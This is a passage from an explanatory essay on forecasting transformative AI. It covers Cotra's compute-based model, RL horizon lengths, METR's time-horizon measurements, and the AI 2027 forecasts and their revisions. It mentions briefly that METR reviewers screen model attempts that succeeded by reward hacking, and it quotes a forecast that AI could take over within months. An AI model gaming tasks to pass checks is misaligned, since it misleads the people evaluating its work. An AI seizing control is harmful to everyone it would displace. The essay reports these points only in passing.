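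The toy task also leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard. The network gets a reward at every step, and its answers don't affect which digit comes next, so it never has to explore. Discussing this result, *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* notes that rare rewards could raise the requirement again. The differences were large in less artificial settings. A network learning to play the video game Dota 2 needed about 2,000 times as much training as one of the same size learning to label digits with a horizon of one step.

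Cotra's model is just as sensitive to how the best model size grows with compute. Hilton and colleagues found that it grows roughly as compute to a power between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the task, though they didn't trust their exact values. A model a thousand times larger requires about 5,600 times more compute if the power is 0.8, a million times more if it is 0.5, and about 32 million times more if it is 0.4.

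### How language models changed the sum

Developers of language models avoid most of the extra compute that long horizons require by combining two kinds of training. They first train the model to predict text, which has a horizon of about a second and supplies nearly all the samples, and then use RL on longer tasks. In this case, $H$ is the average horizon over all the samples.

Suppose a model needs $3 \times 10^{14}$ samples, and one in a million has a horizon of a million seconds while the rest take one second each. The average horizon is

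$$0.999999 \times 1 + 0.000001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 2 \text{ seconds}$$

so the long tasks only double the compute, instead of multiplying it by a million. The model still gets 300 million attempts at long tasks. This works only if prediction has already taught the model most of what those tasks require.

Cotra moved towards this view in 2022. She now thought AI could become transformative by automating enough AI research to speed up progress many times over. A model trained mostly on coding, with quick feedback, might do this even if it learned new skills less efficiently than people do. She explicitly gave weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to about the size of the brain would be enough, with far less data for RL than for the original training. She also raised her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 nearly tenfold. Her median date for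 transformative AI shifted from about 2050 to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030.

According to 80,000 Hours, RL has since grown to account for most of the training compute at the leading companies, but this adds little on Cotra's scale. If RL took 80% of the total, training would use five times as much compute as prediction alone, an increase of less than one order of magnitude. But companies have limited the compute RL needs partly by choosing tasks with quick results. The long-horizon estimate could still apply to work where results take months and practice on shorter tasks doesn't help.

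Scott Alexander argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, that the version with a horizon of seconds is already ruled out, because models can do tasks that take people seconds and are now moving through tasks that take hours. This confuses effective horizon length, which describes how a model gets feedback in training, with METR's time horizon, which describes what the trained model can do. If a model trained mostly on one-second predictions can complete a 16-hour task, training with short effective horizons has produced more capable models than many people expected.

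### Davidson's model and its successors

In Cotra's model, algorithms and chips improve at rates that don't depend on what AI can already do. Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, published a compute-centred model in 2023 that drops this assumption. In his model, AI adds to the labour that improves algorithms and chips as it takes over more research tasks, so developers reach the required compute sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

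The feedback can also reduce how much the assumption about RL matters. Suppose effective compute has to rise by twelve orders of magnitude and grows 3.6-fold a year. Without help from AI, this takes about 22 years. If AI doubles the pace after the first six orders, it takes about 16. The last six orders, which could be the extra compute needed for long-horizon training, then take a little over five years instead of eleven. This time is saved only if developers can train good AI researchers before they have enough compute for the long-horizon training, which is one reason automated AI research matters so much in these models.

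Later forecasts still use effective compute but no longer base the requirement on the human brain. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its model estimates the effective compute this requires from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which provide evidence about current models that wasn't available to Cotra.

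### Putting several routes into one forecast

Cotra's weighted average of six estimates is an example of a more general method. If a forecaster isn't sure which route leads to transformative AI, the chance that it arrives by year $t$ is

$$P(\text{by } t) = \sum_i w_i\,P_i(t)$$

where $w_i$ is the probability that route $i$ is the one that gets there first, and $P_i(t)$ is the chance of arrival by year $t$ if it is. The weights add up to 1, including any weight on "none of these", so the sum doesn't count the same future twice.

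Epoch AI used the same kind of average to combine five published models, with half the weight on Cotra's. Her model gave a 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050, but the average was 27%. The second-largest weight went to a model based mainly on how long people have been trying to build such systems, which gave 11%. The choice of weights can therefore change a forecast as much as anything within a model.

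The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the method. It starts at the end of 2026 and assumes effective RL compute grows tenfold each year.

- **RL on checkable tasks** has a weight of 40%. It needs between 2 and 12 more tenfold increases in RL compute, with every value in that range equally likely.
- **Automated AI research** has a weight of 30%. It needs between 1 and 11 tenfold increases to produce good AI researchers, who then take two years to finish the job.
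- **A new method of learning from experience** has a weight of 30%. It has a 5% chance of succeeding each year, whatever happens to RL.

By the end of 2032, RL compute has had six tenfold increases. The chance that this is enough for the first route is $(6-2)/(12-2)$, or 40%. If each tenfold increase produces only half as much improvement, the first route needs between 4 and 24 of them, and the chance falls to $(6-4)/(24-4)$, or 10%. Halving the improvement also doubles the RL needed for automated research.

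| Route | Weight | By 2032 | By 2036 | By 2032, RL return halved | By 2036, RL return halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on checkable tasks | 40% | 40% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Automated AI research | 30% | 30% | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| New method | 30% | 26% | 40% | 26% | 40% |
| **Weighted total** | | **33%** | **65%** | **15%** | **33%** |

Halving the return to RL delays the 33% point by four years, from 2032 to 2036, and the median by almost six, from early 2035 to late 2040. The third route limits these delays because its probability doesn't depend on RL.

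A forecaster who learned that RL worked poorly should also change the weights on the routes. Changing them to 30%, 20% and 50% raises the 2036 total slightly, from 33% to 35%. In this example, the estimate of how much RL is needed matters much more than the exact split between routes, but the split could easily matter more if the new method were nearly hopeless or almost certain to work.

### How the approach has fared since 2020

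Cotra's largest measurable error was underestimating the growth of effective compute. Astral Codex Ten, using a 2025 review by John Crox, reports that effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth. Better algorithms tripled the effectiveness of each unit of compute every year, compared with the forecasts' assumption of about 1.3-fold improvement. That difference accounts for about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

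Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year. She then lowered the rate, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on the broad abilities of a transformative model. But keeping the 1.7-fold rate would have raised total growth only to about 4.7-fold a year. Most of the error came from using progress on an old, fairly easy task to predict progress at the frontier.

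At 10.7-fold growth, the simplified calculation reaches the short, medium and long requirements in 2029, 2031 and 2034, instead of 2036, 2041 and 2045. The gap between the short and long horizons shrinks from nine years to five, so a large error about RL would now change the forecast by fewer years. When Crox put the newer growth figures into Davidson's model, the model's estimate for AGI moved to 2030.

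That result shows how much one growth rate can change a forecast, but Cotra's requirements remain untested because nobody has trained a transformative model to compare them with. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. If algorithms improved threefold a year for six years, that training compute is equivalent to at most $7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about 1,400 times below the centre of the short-horizon range. If transformative AI arrived in 2027, Cotra's short-horizon estimate would probably have been too high, even though it was the lowest of her neural-network estimates.

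Tying the model's size to the brain can also push the forecast later when training methods improve. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that developers should train language models on more text per parameter than they had been, which let companies get better models from the same compute. In Cotra's framework, however, a brain-sized model now needed more data, and this pushed the date back.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected more broadly that machines might come to use computation in a completely different way from brains, so a biological estimate would be of little use in predicting when AI arrives. He also argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Astral Codex Ten judges that no such shift has occurred, but that he was basically right to expect an earlier date. Cotra had similarly thought that her model underestimated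 the chance of transformative AI in later decades, because the field would probably have found other paths by then.

Training compute also leaves out part of what a developer has to pay for. The reasoning models of 2024 gained much of their ability by using more compute after training, which Cotra's model doesn't track. Final runs are also a minority of research and development compute, and made up 9.6% of OpenAI's in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the share was also low at two Chinese companies, at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax over periods in 2024 and 2025. The Chinese figures combine spending disclosed when the companies went public with estimates of what their released models cost to train. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute is especially uncertain.

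These are shares of spending. They may understate the final runs' share of actual FLOP because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a large, carefully planned run.

If final runs and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, the split doesn't bias a forecast that extrapolates the size of final runs, because experiments grow along with them. The split matters once spending reaches a limit. Cotra's cap allowed a single run to cost 1% of the largest economy's GDP. If final runs still took a tenth of research compute, a run of that size would imply spending 10% of GDP on research compute alone. If 1% were the limit for all research compute, the largest run would be ten times smaller. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would take about four years to make up the difference at the rates Cotra assumed.

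## Forecasts built on measured trends

Forecasters who start from compute have to guess how much training a transformative model would need. Others avoid this by measuring what AI can already do and extending the trend. Most of them use METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled people to complete its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, as quickly as they can. It measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs four hours and another needs nine, the task counts as six hours long. Each model then makes six attempts at every task, and reviewers look for attempts that succeeded by reward hacking, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

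METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In September 2026 the best models had horizons of about 16 hours at 50% reliability and three hours at 80%, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.83. At 99% reliability, the same curve gives less than four minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, so this is only a rough indication of how much reliability a 16-hour horizon leaves out.

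A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From one hour to 27

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), kept that long-run figure but found faster recent doubling, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The revised set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

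In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

These figures give different doubling times. An increase from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours on the old tasks in February, and an increase from there to 27 hours in November is a doubling about every eight months. Because the tasks changed, METR's fitted trend is a better guide to the pace than either comparison.

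Changing the tasks also makes forecasts hard to score. Early in 2026, when the record time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. She withdrew the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* after Opus 4.6 more than doubled the record in two and a half months. In November, METR measured 27 hours, which is close to her original forecast. But the new tasks were harder, and the old ones can no longer measure how far above 24 hours the models would have scored.

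Two outside analyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual scores. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. These adjustments changed the doubling time by no more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error that size shifts a forecast by only about four months. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had used more skilled people on harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

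Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range in 2024 and early 2025, which may have exaggerated the pace of progress that METR measured from 2024. This wouldn't explain fast growth since then.

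### A working year by 2028, or by 2030

A person works about 2,000 hours in a year. Getting from 27 hours to 2,000 takes

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{2000}{27}\right) \approx 6.2$$

doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is about 22 months, which leads to September 2028. At seven months each, it is about 43 months, or mid-2030. Someone who wants 80% reliability would start from three hours in September 2026 and need 9.4 doublings, which takes until about July 2029 even at the faster pace.

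This calculation depends on RL, although it has no explicit term for it. Horizons lengthen because companies develop better base models, use more RL compute, train on harder tasks and allow longer chains of thought. Extending the line assumes that these improvements will together keep having the same effect. In 2024 and 2025, they included the one-off rise in RL's share of training compute.

Some evidence suggests that RL sped up AI progress. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. It found no acceleration on a fourth, a machine-learning test run without external tools, a setup that recent RL hadn't focused on, but it had too little earlier data to be sure.

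If RL accounts for the whole speedup from the old pace to the new one, and that speedup ends after one more year, the first 12 months would bring 3.3 doublings. The remaining 2.9 would take 20 months at the old pace, which would move the 2,000-hour mark from September 2028 to about July 2029.

Horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026, a year and a half after Epoch AI warned that RL compute could sustain its rapid growth for only about another year. Faster pretraining gains, better RL tasks and AI help with research may have made up for slower growth in RL compute. That is a good reason to trust the trend more than any explanation of what drives it. But a forecaster who extends the trend to 2028 still assumes that something will make up for the next slowdown.

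### What a 2,000-hour score would leave out

A model could reach a 2,000-hour horizon and still be some way from transforming the world:

- It might fail half the time, and many jobs need far better than that.
- METR times people who are new to the task, like a freelancer or a recent hire. An employee who knows a project well could do the same work much faster.
- The tasks are well specified, and a program can score them. METR found that models do much worse when people judge the work as a whole.
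- Time horizons differ between fields. METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.
- METR's newer tests of judgement show that a model can do long programming tasks and still be poor at deciding what is worth doing.
- Transformative AI also needs enough chips to run it, customers who use it and, for much of the economy, machines that act in the physical world.

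METR counts only coherent work that can't easily be split up, so 1,000 separate one-hour problems still count as a one-hour task. Many jobs consist largely of short tasks, and AI with a time horizon of days might do most of the work in them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes a common reading of the chart, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The chart can't show whether this will happen, because it doesn't measure how jobs divide into tasks.

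The best evidence on the gap between forecasts and real work comes from OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own work, which *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares with extrapolations of METR's chart. Naam's estimates imply that at 80% reliability, AI could handle real tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. An extrapolation for September gave 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the OpenAI estimate and 177 times the Google one. Naam also finds that the length of tasks AI could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than forecast.

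The comparison exaggerates the gap with METR's actual measurements, because the 26.7 hours was reconstructed from scores on a broader capability index. The best measured 80% horizon in September was about three hours, 15 times OpenAI's figure. Some real tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% were, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

The gap between real work and the benchmark is smaller at 50% reliability. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a 46% success rate for OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks. This suggests a real-work horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, so real work would trail the benchmark by about a year if both improved at METR's pace. If Naam is right that AI is improving more slowly on real work, the delay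 will grow.

### Greenblatt's and Ord's forecasts

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought at the start of 2025 that a big RL scale-up might bring very fast progress that year, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check. That could have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of just over two hours.

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that AI time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, and thought a single jump with o3 might explain the difference. He expected them to double about every 170 days over the next two years. He lowered his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

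That pace was too slow compared with METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The projected time horizon was closer. Greenblatt's rate gives 15.5 hours by 20 November 2026 when applied to METR's original figure for GPT-5, or 24 hours when applied to the 214 minutes that METR raised it to in January.

Greenblatt read the RL evidence of 2025 fairly well, but he overestimated how long a task models would have to handle before they could usefully help with research. He thought automation might start to speed up AI research substantially once models could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability, which looked about four years away. But METR concluded within 15 months that AI was probably responsible for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, when the best models could still do only hours-long tasks that reliably.

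Ord also moved towards longer timelines in late 2025 because of the cost of further RL, though he gave no date. Faster pretraining gains in 2026 then weakened his case.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. Its forecast allowed time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. The idea is that a worker who can plan, notice mistakes and recover over a few months may need few new skills to do the same over a few years. If so, RL practice on shorter tasks would eventually carry over to tasks of almost any length.

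If the next doubling of the time horizon takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in 17 months, compared with 22 if the doubling time stays constant. The shrinking doubling times add up to 36 months, so the horizon would become infinite at that point. Several years of past data can fit both this curve and an ordinary exponential reasonably well.

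Early results pointed to slower progress than the scenario predicted. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, gave GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. A commenter pointed out that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter was right to doubt the curve, since even in September 2026 the best models managed only about three hours.

The AI Futures Project then moved its forecasts later. At the turn of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had a median of late 2029 for an automated coder, an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human software engineers. The project also objected to press reports about the change and said it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines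 Update* (2026) soon put Kokotajlo's median earlier again, at mid-2028.

By August the project had also become somewhat less confident in time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. Doubling that gain makes them twice as fast, and doubling it again makes them three times as fast.

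METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts much more than any of this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Once it exists, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo expected it soonest, and he gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

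Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the runs to show a smaller speed-up in May. These results support one another less than they appear to, because most start from the same few Anthropic figures.

Keeping only the matching runs also treats METR's estimate as correct. Three months earlier, the project's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 70% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Starting from 4%, the chance that it is real rises only to

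$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.7}{0.04 \times 0.7 + 0.96 \times 0.1} \approx 23\%$$

The 70% and 10% are invented. Someone who trusted METR more, or the old model less, would get a much higher figure, so a date in 2027 is plausible, but it depends heavily on one estimate that outsiders can't check.

### Dates for AI researchers and dates for transformative AI

The forecasts with the earliest dates mostly concern AI research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028, and said in September that it was on track. That date is a goal rather than a probability estimate, and the milestone is easier to reach than replacing the best human team.

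Forecast dates for more general systems have also moved closer. Demis Hassabis said in May that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner, and in October that it was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

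| What arrives | Who forecast it, and when | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably in 2027 |
| Full automation of AI research | Greenblatt, August 2025 | 15% by the start of 2029, 45% by the start of 2033 |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AGI | Hassabis, October 2026 | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
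| Superintelligence | Patel, November 2026 | By 2030 |
| AI capable of transformative effects | 80,000 Hours, October 2026 | About 40% within a few years |
| Transformative AI | Cotra, 2022 | 15% by 2030, median 2040 |

Only the last two rows are about transformative AI, and Cotra's dates are four years old. A forecaster who starts with a date for AI researchers has to add the time those researchers need to find better methods and the time the results need to affect the world. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Suppose also that the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030 is 50% if that happens and 10% otherwise. The total chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030 is then $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1$, or 34%. Someone who thinks a superhuman AI researcher is likely by the end of 2027 can therefore still think transformative AI by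 the end of 2030 is unlikely.

People who expect a longer wait have different reasons. Nathan Lambert doesn't expect automated research to lead to general superintelligence. Naam doubts that benchmark gains reach real work fast enough. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks and thinks a fuller understanding needs much more work. Steven Byrnes's forecast is for brain-like AI, which he expects between 2030 and 2050. A faster time-horizon trend should count against Lambert's and Naam's views more than Byrnes's, because his forecast hardly depends on it.

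Recent experience favours the faster forecasts, at least on benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitical forecasting, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

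Nobody has tested that correction on longer forecasts. If it applies, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, which would put AGI between late 2028 and late 2035. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes a company forecast that is nearly due. In March 2025, Anthropic expected systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. AI has since proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, but people still make the most important contributions to training new models, so the predicted date will probably prove at least a little too early.
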